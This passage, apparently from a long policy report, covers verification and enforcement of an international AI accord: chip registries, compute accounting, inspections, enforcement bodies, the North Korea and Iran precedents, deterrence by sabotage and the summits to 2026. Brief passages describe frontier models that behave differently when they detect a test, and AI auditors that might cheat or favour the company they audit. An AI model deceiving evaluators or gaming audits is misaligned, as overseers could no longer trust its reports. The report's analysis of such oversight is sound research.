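A thousand such chips could finish the run in about 29 days. The table applies the same calculation to other runs, using the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100 and 1.4 kilowatts of power per chip, including its share of servers and cooling.

| Size of run | Time on one chip | Chips needed to finish in 29 days | Price of the chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
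| 10²² FLOP | 289 days | 10 | $310,000 | 14 kilowatts |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 79 years | 1,000 | $31 million | 1.4 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7,900 years | 100,000 | $3.1 billion | 140 megawatts |

A hundred thousand chips need a large building and a major power connection, which are hard to hide. A thousand chips are easier to hide, and a cheater willing to wait nine and a half months could use only 100. The lower the limit on training, the more inspectors have to rely on knowing where the chips went after leaving the factory.

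### Tracking chips from the factory

One company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspectors at TSMC's plants and a few others could record the identity and buyer of nearly every new chip. Owners would then report each sale, move and disposal, and inspectors would ask to see chips chosen at random.

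Suppose a country has a million registered chips and has secretly diverted 10,000 of them. If inspectors ask for 300 chips at random, the chance that at least one is missing is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

If the country has diverted only 1,000 chips, the chance falls to about 26 percent, and inspectors would have to ask for about 3,000 chips to get back to 95 percent. That is still practical, provided the owner cannot pass off one chip as another.

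Inspectors could also check a chip's location remotely. A server sends the chip a coded message that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometers away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method reveals only a rough location, which helps keep the exact site secret. It fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because another device could then answer in the chip's place.

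Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Nvidia alone was expected to ship at least 1.5 million H100s in 2024, and nobody registered them for this purpose. Under the MIRI draft, intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data and informants. A registry that started late would track new chips reliably long before old ones.

A registry would also give rivals a list of data centers that they might attack in a war. Baker and colleagues think governments could tolerate this, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

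### Finding and inspecting data centers

Satellites can photograph a large data center under construction, and infrared cameras can detect its heat, but neither shows whether the computers inside are training AI or simulating the climate. Electricity data doesn't show this either, and Ansari found no published study of how often monitoring it would raise false alarms. Electricity monitoring could also easily have missed BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train but drew only about 150 kilowatts on average.

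Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers. A cheater can disguise a data center or divide the work among many, but each one still needs chips from a narrow supply chain.

Once inspectors know about a site, they can visit it to count the chips, compare them with the registry, and install cameras to show whether anyone moves or alters them. Visits during construction would help rule out hidden rooms. None of this requires new technology, but it takes many people. Inspectors also cannot tell what a running chip is computing by looking at it.

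Military data centers are the hardest sites to check. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders, includes a draft treaty whose notes suggest different procedures for sensitive sites. These sites would still need proof that nobody uses them for dangerous AI, and the notes acknowledge that other parties may consider the arrangement unfair. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests that governments prepare by keeping AI chips away from other secret equipment, so that inspectors can see the chips without seeing that equipment.

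### Checking what the chips compute

Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. During the run, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and records the data used. Inspectors choose a few of the intervals between saves at random, repeat the training from the start of each, and check whether the result approximately matches the next saved weights. A match is good evidence that the run took place as declared, although researchers are still looking for reliable ways to catch forged records.

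Repeating a run does not show that the chips did nothing else. To check for other work, inspectors would compare the chip-hours that all the verified jobs needed with the chip-hours available. A data center with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 694,000. If verified jobs account for 95 percent of the total, the remaining 360,000 chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run of that size, but over two months the remainder would reach 720,000, which is enough.

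In a data center with 100,000 chips, the unexplained 5 percent would be enough for five such runs every month. Plutonium accounting at large plants has the same weakness. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the same data center would need about 19 months to accumulate enough unexplained time for one forbidden run. Accounting for chip time therefore works much better with a high limit than with a low one.

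Devices attached to the chips could reduce the unexplained share. Some would sample the data passing between chips and compare it with what the declared job should produce. Others would measure power use, since chips that draw more power than their declared work requires may be doing something else. Engineers could add many of these devices to existing data centers, but the most thorough devices for reading data would require redesigned networking equipment. Precise coverage might take a device for nearly every chip, or millions in total.

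A more direct method is to have each chip record its own work. A feature called secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, and that software could keep a signed record of every job. But the party under inspection holds the chips and may have designed them. Baker and colleagues list many failures of similar security features, including an Intel module that a graduate student broke with a laptop in 2020. Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws in chips they have already sold. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

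Ansari argues that chips do not have to be tamper-proof. Even a government laboratory would struggle to alter thousands of chips one by one, so it may be enough that tampering leaves marks inspectors can find. The greater danger is a hidden flaw added at the design stage, because it would be in every chip of that model.

A cruder option is to limit the cables that connect chips. Chips usually have to exchange much more data to train a model than to answer users' questions. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate freely with one another but allow only a slow connection to the outside. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising because inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code. However, researchers keep finding ways to train models over slower connections, which makes the limit less effective.

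### Interviews, whistleblowers and spies

Employees can tell inspectors things that sensors cannot detect, such as what a project is for. Many people may work on a single large model. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees read some of their employer's declarations so that they can spot false ones. Regular private meetings between employees and inspectors would make it harder for a government to silence witnesses, and rewards would encourage people to come forward. Agreed limits on what inspectors may ask would protect trade secrets.

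If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it is about 94 percent. For a team of 20, it is 18 percent. Even the first figure may be too optimistic, because the Soviet germ-weapons program stayed largely secret for 16 years despite having 50,000 workers. A government that can punish employees and their families can make each of them very unlikely to speak out.

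Automating research also reduces the number of people who could witness a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that an accord could require AI systems that do research to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Scher and Thiergart think developers could probably build this behavior into current models after a few years of work, but that doing so may be extremely difficult with more capable models. A government planning to cheat could remove the behavior, though the people who removed it would be potential witnesses.

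Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's cooperation, and they have often alerted the IAEA to them. But countries without strong agencies would have to trust those that have them, and a government may be unwilling to reveal how it obtained its evidence.

### Why several methods are stronger than one

*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a 2024 survey, compares combined methods to slices of Swiss cheese, in which the holes in one slice are covered by the next. The benefit depends on putting the extra slices in the right place. In the earlier example, inspectors would catch 20 percent of violations in hidden data centers. Two more independent methods, each with a 50 percent chance of finding a hidden site, would raise that to

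1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 80 percent

Spending the same effort on declared data centers would not have changed the cheater's best option.

Defeating one method can also expose the cheater to another. Someone sabotaging a chip's security features would need help from designers or factory staff, any of whom might reveal the plan. The methods are less independent when they share a weak point. If the traffic taps and power sensors send their data to the same computers for analysis, an attacker who controls those computers can defeat both.

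More methods also produce more false alarms. If six methods each had a 5 percent chance of wrongly flagging an honest country in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 26 percent. Baker and colleagues propose responding in steps, starting with a request for an explanation, then a closer inspection and, if doubts remain, a temporary pause at the data center.

### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

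An inspector who can see everything in an AI company could also steal its most valuable technology. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal scheme as one that demonstrates compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. Nuclear inspections pose a milder form of this problem, because an inspector cannot carry away an enrichment plant. A copy of a model's weights, however, fits on a small storage device, and a rival with enough chips could use it immediately.

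Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that rival governments would build and guard together. A developer's equipment would first produce cryptographic commitments for its models, data and code. These are short strings that don't reveal the content but would no longer match if it were changed. The developer would later bring the originals to the center, where software would check them against the strings and run the agreed tests. Only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", would leave the building. The inspectors' test questions would also stay secret, so developers could not train models to pass the tests.

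Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing on a small scale with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy tools. A data center that the United States and China both trusted would be much harder to build. Each would suspect the other of hiding spying equipment in it, or in the devices attached to chips. Baker and colleagues recommend that both sides use simple, public designs and that each take apart a random sample.

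Giving inspectors more access can make up for immature technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes read-only access to companies' internal messages and records of experiments, and inspectors who work beside the staff. Companies already keep such records, so this could start quickly. It would also expose nearly everything a company knows. Allies might accept that, but rivals that regard AI as a military secret probably would not.

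### What makes violations easier to hide

Every method based on chips becomes less useful as better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous model requires. Distributed training, in which computers in different places work on one model, also weakens these methods. The MIRI draft leaves 16-chip groups unmonitored, and 63 of them would have 1,008 chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month if they could work together as efficiently as chips in one building.

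As far as anyone knows, developers cannot yet train frontier models across widely scattered sites. But Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one project, the computers had to synchronize only once every 38 minutes. Harack and colleagues assume, to be cautious, that distributed training will lose very little efficiency. If that is right, inspectors would have to watch small data centers as well as large ones. Chip registries and whistleblowers would remain useful, because a distributed project would still have to obtain chips and would need many people to run its sites.

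Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, that is less than 10²² FLOP, which is within reach of a single unmonitored group. Reinforcement learning can take far more, but much of that compute is spent generating answers, which looks like ordinary use. A model can also solve harder problems without further training if its users give it more computing time for each answer.

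An accord that controlled only large training runs would miss all of this. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights of powerful models inside closely monitored data centers, so that nobody can modify or run them elsewhere. That would not work for models whose weights are already public, and it would require inspectors to monitor how people use a model. The notes on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies describe this as much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. According to the notes, existing models in August 2025 were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. It matters more now that AI systems do a growing part of AI research.

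Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot permanently prevent a particular capability from spreading. It could monitor the most advanced projects and give governments time to prepare defenses before others catch up.

### Chips compared with fissile material

Supporters of an "IAEA for AI" often compare chips with the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons. Both are physical, hard to make and essential to the dangerous product. In some ways chips are easier to track. They come in separate units, so a missing chip cannot be explained as residue in a pipe, as missing nuclear material sometimes can. They also go out of date within years, whereas plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. A few thousand unregistered old chips would therefore make up a shrinking share of the world's supply, though better algorithms would partly offset this.

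Nuclear inspectors have an easier job in other ways. Plutonium gives off radiation, and a secret plant can leave traces in dust that inspectors collect. A chip that has trained a forbidden model looks the same as it did before. A bomb also uses up its plutonium, while the same chips can train one model after another. Each model can be copied without limit, so finding the chips after a violation does not recover the models they trained.

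Fujimoto and Benz add that AI has no equivalent of the physical measurements behind nuclear inspections, because no method can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Researchers who study the inner workings of models hope to develop one, but they have not yet produced conclusive evidence that experts generally accept. Tracking chips, as nuclear inspectors track fissile material, would therefore work well for an accord that limits the amount of training but poorly for one that limits what AI can do.

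### How long it would take to build

In an April 2026 survey, Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into four levels of readiness. Physical inspections, rough power monitoring and cloud companies' billing records are ready for use. Chip registries and software that checks a chip's location need engineering work but no fundamental research. Tamper-resistant counters inside chips and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained still need research. The most speculative proposals include chips that would start a large run only after several governments had approved it with digital signatures. Ansari finds that a treaty would depend most on the mechanisms furthest from ready.

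| Goal | Published estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Start physical inspections | Immediately, if governments allow access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Build and install devices attached to chips | Perhaps several months of focused work | Harack and colleagues |
| Design and test a secure processor to add to existing chips | Less than two years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Verify rules for data centers as a whole | Possible after five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
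| Put usage counters inside most AI chips | 18 months to four years of development, then four years to spread | Ansari |

The estimates suggest that governments could have crude methods of checking compliance within months and good ones in roughly two to five years, though the best chip features would take longer. All of them assume a determined effort, which had barely begun when the researchers made the estimates. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading approach, a secure processor that monitors an AI chip. That is less than 0.1 percent of what OpenAI spent on research and development that year.

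By mid-2026, engineers had started testing verification equipment. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes its own pilot, which taps the network traffic of a rack of Nvidia H200s and repeats some of the computations. Another company, Lucid Computing, was letting a government-funded team attack its equipment and publish the results, including failures. Both companies build verification tools and would benefit from an accord. A system that works on one rack may fail in a 100,000-chip data center whose owner is trying to defeat it.

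Waiting is also risky. Ansari warns that chipmaking could spread to more countries before the most useful mechanisms are ready, and then no small group of manufacturers could install them everywhere.

### Can inspectors judge what they inspect?

Judging whether a model is dangerous takes far more knowledge of AI than counting chips does. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that oversight assumes the overseer can evaluate what it oversees, and that this assumption weakens as AI becomes more capable. If a company keeps a simple program secret, a court can order it to disclose the code, which a competent statistician can then assess. But inspectors may have all of a frontier model's weights and training records and still not know what it can do, especially if it behaves differently when it detects a test.

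Rost bases this pattern on six cases, which he rated alone. He acknowledges that the cases with the most capable AI also had some of the weakest institutions, so he cannot tell which caused the problems. But the concern does not depend on his ratings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) states that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. It describes four levels of auditing, the highest of which is meant to detect active deception. According to Ansari, that level is not yet feasible.

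One reply is to write rules that require less judgment. Inspectors can check whether a run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, or whether a developer carried out an agreed test, without being able to build the model themselves. Similarly, nuclear inspectors need not be better at designing reactors than the people who run them. This works as long as the rule remains a good stand-in for the danger. As algorithms improve, a fixed cap on compute will become a worse one, and inspectors will have to make more of the difficult judgments the cap was supposed to avoid.

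Inspectors could also use the developers' expertise. Evaluators who work inside the companies can question the people who built a model, and AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors use the company's own AI agents, or outside ones they trust, to search its records for violations. AI auditors could read far more than people can, and inspectors could erase the auditors' memory afterwards to protect secrets. But a company's own agents might share the faults of the model under inspection or favor the company. Inspectors would therefore have to test the auditors too, for example by planting violations in the records and counting how many the auditors find. This test would only cover the kinds of cheating inspectors already know about, and a more capable model might find other ways to cheat.

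## Who would enforce an accord, and how

Inspectors can report that a data center has trained a forbidden model, but someone else has to decide whether this is a violation and how to respond. In the nuclear regime, those decisions belong to the IAEA's Board of Governors and the UN Security Council. The two published versions of MIRI's draft agreement assign them to very different bodies.

### Who decides

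In the earlier version of the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, *Article III* creates an International Superintelligence Agency with the same three organs as the OPCW. A Conference of the Parties, in which every member has one vote, meets at least once a year to set policy and the budget. An Executive Council of 15 members approves challenge inspections. Five seats go to the permanent members of the Security Council, and the conference fills the other ten by region for two-year terms. A Technical Secretariat under a director-general tracks chips and checks their use. In an emergency, the director-general can change the limits on training for up to 30 days without consulting anyone.

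The November 2025 version drops the conference and starts with a council of the United States and China, which must agree on every decision. A Coalition Technical Body replaces the secretariat, and either country can veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement is viable without both countries.

| Body | Members | What it takes to act | Can an accused superpower block action? |
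|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA board | 35 | Usually a majority | No, but the board cannot impose binding sanctions |
| UN Security Council | 15 | Nine votes and no veto | Yes |
| OPCW council, on challenge inspections | 41 | An inspection goes ahead unless 31 vote to stop it | No |
| MIRI draft, earlier version | 15 | Usually a majority | No |
| MIRI draft, later version | 2 at first | Agreement of all members | Yes |

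Under the later version, if China suspected a secret data center in Nevada, the United States could veto both the inspection and any finding of a violation. The council could therefore discipline every country except the two most likely to build superintelligence. Those two would have to rely on their own intelligence agencies and on threats against each other.

The earlier version removes the veto, so the ten elected members could order an inspection even if all five permanent members opposed it. But Acheson's objection to the Baruch Plan applies here too. He argued that a great power caught cheating would not submit to a vote.

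### From a question to a penalty

Under either version, a dispute would normally start with a question to the accused country, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for the same step, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Article XI Dispute Resolution*. If the explanation does not satisfy the accuser, the council can order a challenge inspection, and the later version requires the country to admit inspectors within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend stronger action.

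| Response | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Brazil and the IAEA agreeing on access to Resende | A cheater can use the talks to gain time |
| Loss of benefits | Syria losing its rights in the OPCW | Does little to a country that can do without them |
| Denial of chips | American export controls | Chips already in the country keep working |
| Sanctions | UN sanctions on North Korea and Iran | Slow, and other countries may evade them |
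| Sabotage | The Stuxnet attack on Iranian centrifuges | Causes delay, and may provoke retaliation |
| Force | The 2025 strikes on Iran | May start a war and end inspections |

The milder responses work best on countries that depend on others for AI. The United States and China have their own models and large stocks of chips, so these responses would hurt them much less.

### When cheating does not pay

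A government that weighs only costs and benefits will keep an accord if the penalty it expects for cheating is larger than the gain it expects. If p is the chance that others catch and punish it, cheating does not pay when

p × penalty > (1 − p) × gain

With a gain of 10, p must be higher than one in three if the penalty is 20, and higher than two in three if the penalty is only 5.

The probability p depends on both catching a cheater and imposing the penalty. If vetoes and reluctant allies blocked the larger penalty half the time, the chance of detection would have to exceed two in three to deter cheating. If they blocked it two-thirds of the time, even certain detection would not be enough.

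The size of the gain is a bigger problem. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance might value that gain at 1,000. If the penalty were 20, the chance of punishment would have to exceed 98 percent to deter it. Raising the penalty may not help, because a country that succeeded might be too powerful to punish. When the gain is that large, enforcement has to stop the project before it is finished.

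### Acting in time

This gives a second condition:

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

Suppose a country expels the inspectors from a monitored data center with 100,000 H100s and starts a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The run would take about 29 days, by the same arithmetic that inspectors would use for declared runs. Other countries would know within a day. If they allow five days for an explanation, one day for access and a week for debate, they have about two weeks left to stop the run. Sanctions would do almost nothing in that time, so only sabotage, force or cutting the power could work.

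A secret project is harder to stop in time. A thousand hidden chips could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, so inspectors who took two months to find them would arrive a month late. The delay would probably not be catastrophic, because the draft sets its limit cautiously low to give governments extra time, though nobody knows how much.

Governments could also prepare the response in advance. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's data centers, chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licenses, and data centers located in third countries, which could seize them. Their draft includes none of these. Each would cut the response time to hours or days, but a rival could also use a shutdown switch as a weapon.

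### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. The inspectors' samples from the Yongbyon nuclear complex did not match North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had produced. In February 1993, the IAEA asked to see two undeclared sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, but suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

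The United States considered bombing Yongbyon in 1994 but feared a war that could devastate Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. Instead, it negotiated a freeze on plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

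Governments had more than 13 years to act between the inspectors' discovery and the test, but they had no penalty that they were willing to impose and that North Korea feared more than it wanted the bomb. The Security Council imposed sanctions within a week of the test, but the program continued. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. The freeze had kept Yongbyon from producing plutonium for eight years, which is probably a longer delay than any punishment achieved.

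### Iran

In 2002 an opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The Security Council began imposing sanctions in 2006, and Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of the plant's centrifuges in about 2010. Under a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran limited its enrichment to 3.67 percent and its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kg, and most of the sanctions ended. American officials estimated that the limits lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year, which gave other countries much longer to respond.

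The deal also kept permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing the return of sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. An AI accord could copy this rule, for example by ending a violator's chip supply automatically unless the council voted to continue it.

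The United States was the first party to abandon the deal. President Trump withdrew in 2018, although the IAEA had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran started to exceed them in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60 percent by 2021. In September 2025, Britain, France and Germany brought back the UN sanctions through a procedure that could not be vetoed. Russia and China refused to recognize the sanctions, and the procedure could not make unwilling governments enforce them.

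By then Iran's nuclear plants had come under attack. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. According to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

The bombing also left inspectors without most of their knowledge of Iran's nuclear program. By November 2026 Iran had still not let them return to any of the bombed sites. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency's last estimate of the highly enriched stockpile, 440.9 kg, dates from the day the bombing began. At 60 percent enrichment, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times what the IAEA considers enough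 for a bomb. Inspectors were due to make their first inspection of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, that same day. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)).

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argues that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). Grossi, the agency's head, replies that Iran is legally obliged to grant access (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)).

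After the 2025 strikes, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on February 28, 2026, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Under a June memorandum, Iran had to at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them (AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026)). In early December, talks were stalled and the United States and Iran were still exchanging strikes (ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026)).

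A threat works only when its target expects to be safe if it complies. Trump said in November that renewed attacks were "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress (Salem 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*), but a month later Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said there was "no trust."

Force has worked better against programs that depended on one building. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and there is no sign that Syria rebuilt it. But after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq continued its nuclear program in secret plants that inspectors missed until 1991. A frontier data center resembles the Syrian reactor in being large, fixed and expensive to replace, but someone can copy the model's weights and move them elsewhere before an attack.

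Other governments may also notice that North Korea left the treaty, built a bomb and has not been attacked, whereas Iran was bombed while it was still a member and had no bomb. The comparison is imperfect, since North Korea could threaten Seoul long before it had a bomb. But the contrast still gives a country that expects an attack a reason to finish its project quickly.

### The clause on force

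Arms treaties rarely mention attacks on violators. The MIRI draft does, in an article on "Protective Actions". It lets any member take necessary and proportionate action to stop anyone from building superintelligence, if there is credible evidence that they are doing so or are about to. This can include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centers. Article XII of *If Anyone Builds It* treats such action as a last resort. Except in emergencies, members must first try measures such as trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

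The attacker must publicly state its purpose, its targets, and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or try to change the regime, and it must limit harm to civilians where practical. Other members promise not to retaliate. The council reviews each attack afterwards and can penalize a member that acted without good reason.

Scher and colleagues defend writing permission to attack into the treaty. They argue that states attack programs they fear whether or not a treaty permits it, so a written clause can at least warn potential violators and limit what attackers do. They cite the 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, but note that precedents show only that a measure is feasible, not that it will work.

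The clause applies more widely than its stated purpose suggests, because the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is aiming at superintelligence. Read literally, the clause could expose a country to attack for training another model like DeepSeek-R1, although the requirement that force be necessary and proportionate should prevent this.

Its legal basis is also doubtful. The draft relies on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Israel made a similar argument for its strike on Osirak, which the Security Council unanimously condemned. Members of an accord could agree not to complain about attacks on one another, but they could not give up the rights of countries that never joined. The Charter also overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

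### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes relying on threats without waiting for a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the AI company Scale AI at the time. They expect treaties without such threats to fail because militaries want the capabilities a treaty would forbid.

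They call their alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival nearing superintelligence has reason to disable the rival's project, because the first state would be in danger whether the rival controlled the AI or lost control of it. If every government knows this, none should expect to finish such a project without interference.

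The attacks would escalate in steps, starting with spies reading a developer's messages. Insiders or hackers could then quietly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that was not enough, a state could openly launch a cyberattack on the data center's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the center itself. Building underground would offer limited protection because, by the paper's estimate, it takes three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

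Hendrycks and his coauthors argue that this situation already exists but needs maintenance. They say governments should tell one another what each step means, build large data centers far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972. Governments should also use inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. The result would look much like an accord, and the paper even suggests joint off-switches.

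Barnett and Scher (2025) add in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that stability requires each side to be able to see what the other is doing and stop it. Both become harder as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. Secret sabotage is also a weak deterrent, because a government that blames a failed training run on a software bug loses time but has no new reason to fear sabotage.

### Escalation, error and abuse

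An attack meant to stop one training run could start a war, because a government whose power plant fails may not know whether the attacker wants to delay a model or prepare an invasion. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that deterrence works only if the main governments already share certain beliefs about it, and that someone may always fail to get the message. It replies that an unrestrained race also raises the risk of escalation. That is a fair answer to those who favor racing, but it does not show that sabotage is safer than an accord with milder penalties.

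Error is likely because violations are rare. Suppose one country in 100 is cheating, and a monitoring system flags 90 percent of cheaters but also 5 percent of honest countries. It will flag 0.9 cheaters and 4.95 honest countries on average, so the chance that a flagged country is guilty is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 4.95) ≈ 15 percent

If a second, independent method with the same error rates also flags the country, the chance rises to 77 percent. A third raises it to 98 percent. This is a strong argument for consultation and inspection before any attack, but those steps take time, which the breakout condition makes scarce. Governments may also ignore the evidence. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programs that UN inspectors there had not found and that turned out not to exist.

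Strong states could abuse the right to attack, and few others could use it. Under the later MIRI draft, the United States or China could bomb a smaller country's data center and then veto the council's finding that the attack was unjustified. Members would also promise not to retaliate, which makes an attack less risky. The draft's defenders can reply that powerful countries already attack without permission, and that requiring them to explain themselves is better than nothing. The earlier version has a better safeguard, because the attacker cannot veto the review. Negotiators could keep the smaller council and still bar a member from voting on its own conduct.

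Neither proposal offers a convincing way to respond to a violation by a nuclear power. If China bombed an American data center and promised to stop there, a president with only minutes to decide how to respond could put little trust in that promise. Enforcement between nuclear powers would probably have to depend on sabotage, the loss of benefits, and the other side's freedom to resume its own development.

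### States outside the accord

An accord between the United States and China would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. Other countries would therefore have to join or be kept from catching up.

The If Anyone Builds It draft offers members, but not non-members, security and access to AI for permitted uses. Under *Article I*, only members may own or operate AI chips and chipmaking equipment that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Members would enforce this with export controls and, if necessary, sanctions. The clause on the use of force also applies to non-members.

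Trade restrictions can persuade countries to join a treaty. The Montreal Protocol barred its members from trading ozone-depleting chemicals with outsiders, and eventually every country in the world joined. It also paid poorer countries to switch to substitutes that did the same job. An AI accord has no substitute to offer a country that wants a frontier model, so it would need to offer more in return.

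The draft MIRI agreement is much harsher on outsiders than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India never joined that treaty, so it did not violate it by building a bomb. A country that refused to join the MIRI agreement would still face its limits, although treaties normally bind only the states that accept them. Taiwan, whose chips any accord would have to cover, is a special case because many governments do not recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one under which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

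A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment during that year. This would close the loophole that North Korea used, but only if the departing country cooperated. A country that had decided to build superintelligence could keep its chips and start training on the day it gave notice, and the other members would again have to estimate how long they had before breakout.

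## What governments have agreed, from 2023 to December 2026

Governments have not yet made an AI agreement that would need such enforcement. Between November 2023 and early December 2026, they produced four summit declarations, a human-rights treaty, two UN bodies, several rival partnerships, and a promise by the United States and China to warn each other of serious incidents. Most of these are not binding, and the ones that are do not cap frontier AI.

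### Four summits

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration recognized that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. Three more summits followed, and each ended with a voluntary text.

| Summit | Who joined | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Risks of frontier AI |
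| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China; separately, 16 companies | Thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | Access, jobs, sustainability |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Spreading AI's benefits |

At Bletchley, a smaller group of governments that did not include China also agreed with leading companies to cooperate on testing new models before and after release. Britain asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead a review of the scientific evidence, and its first full edition came out in January 2025.

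The Seoul summit came closest to a limit on development. Sixteen companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish the level at which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. But each company chooses its own level, judges its own models and can change its mind. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic has gone back and forth on the value of slowing down unilaterally. Ministers in Seoul also said they would work on shared thresholds, but the Paris statement contained none.

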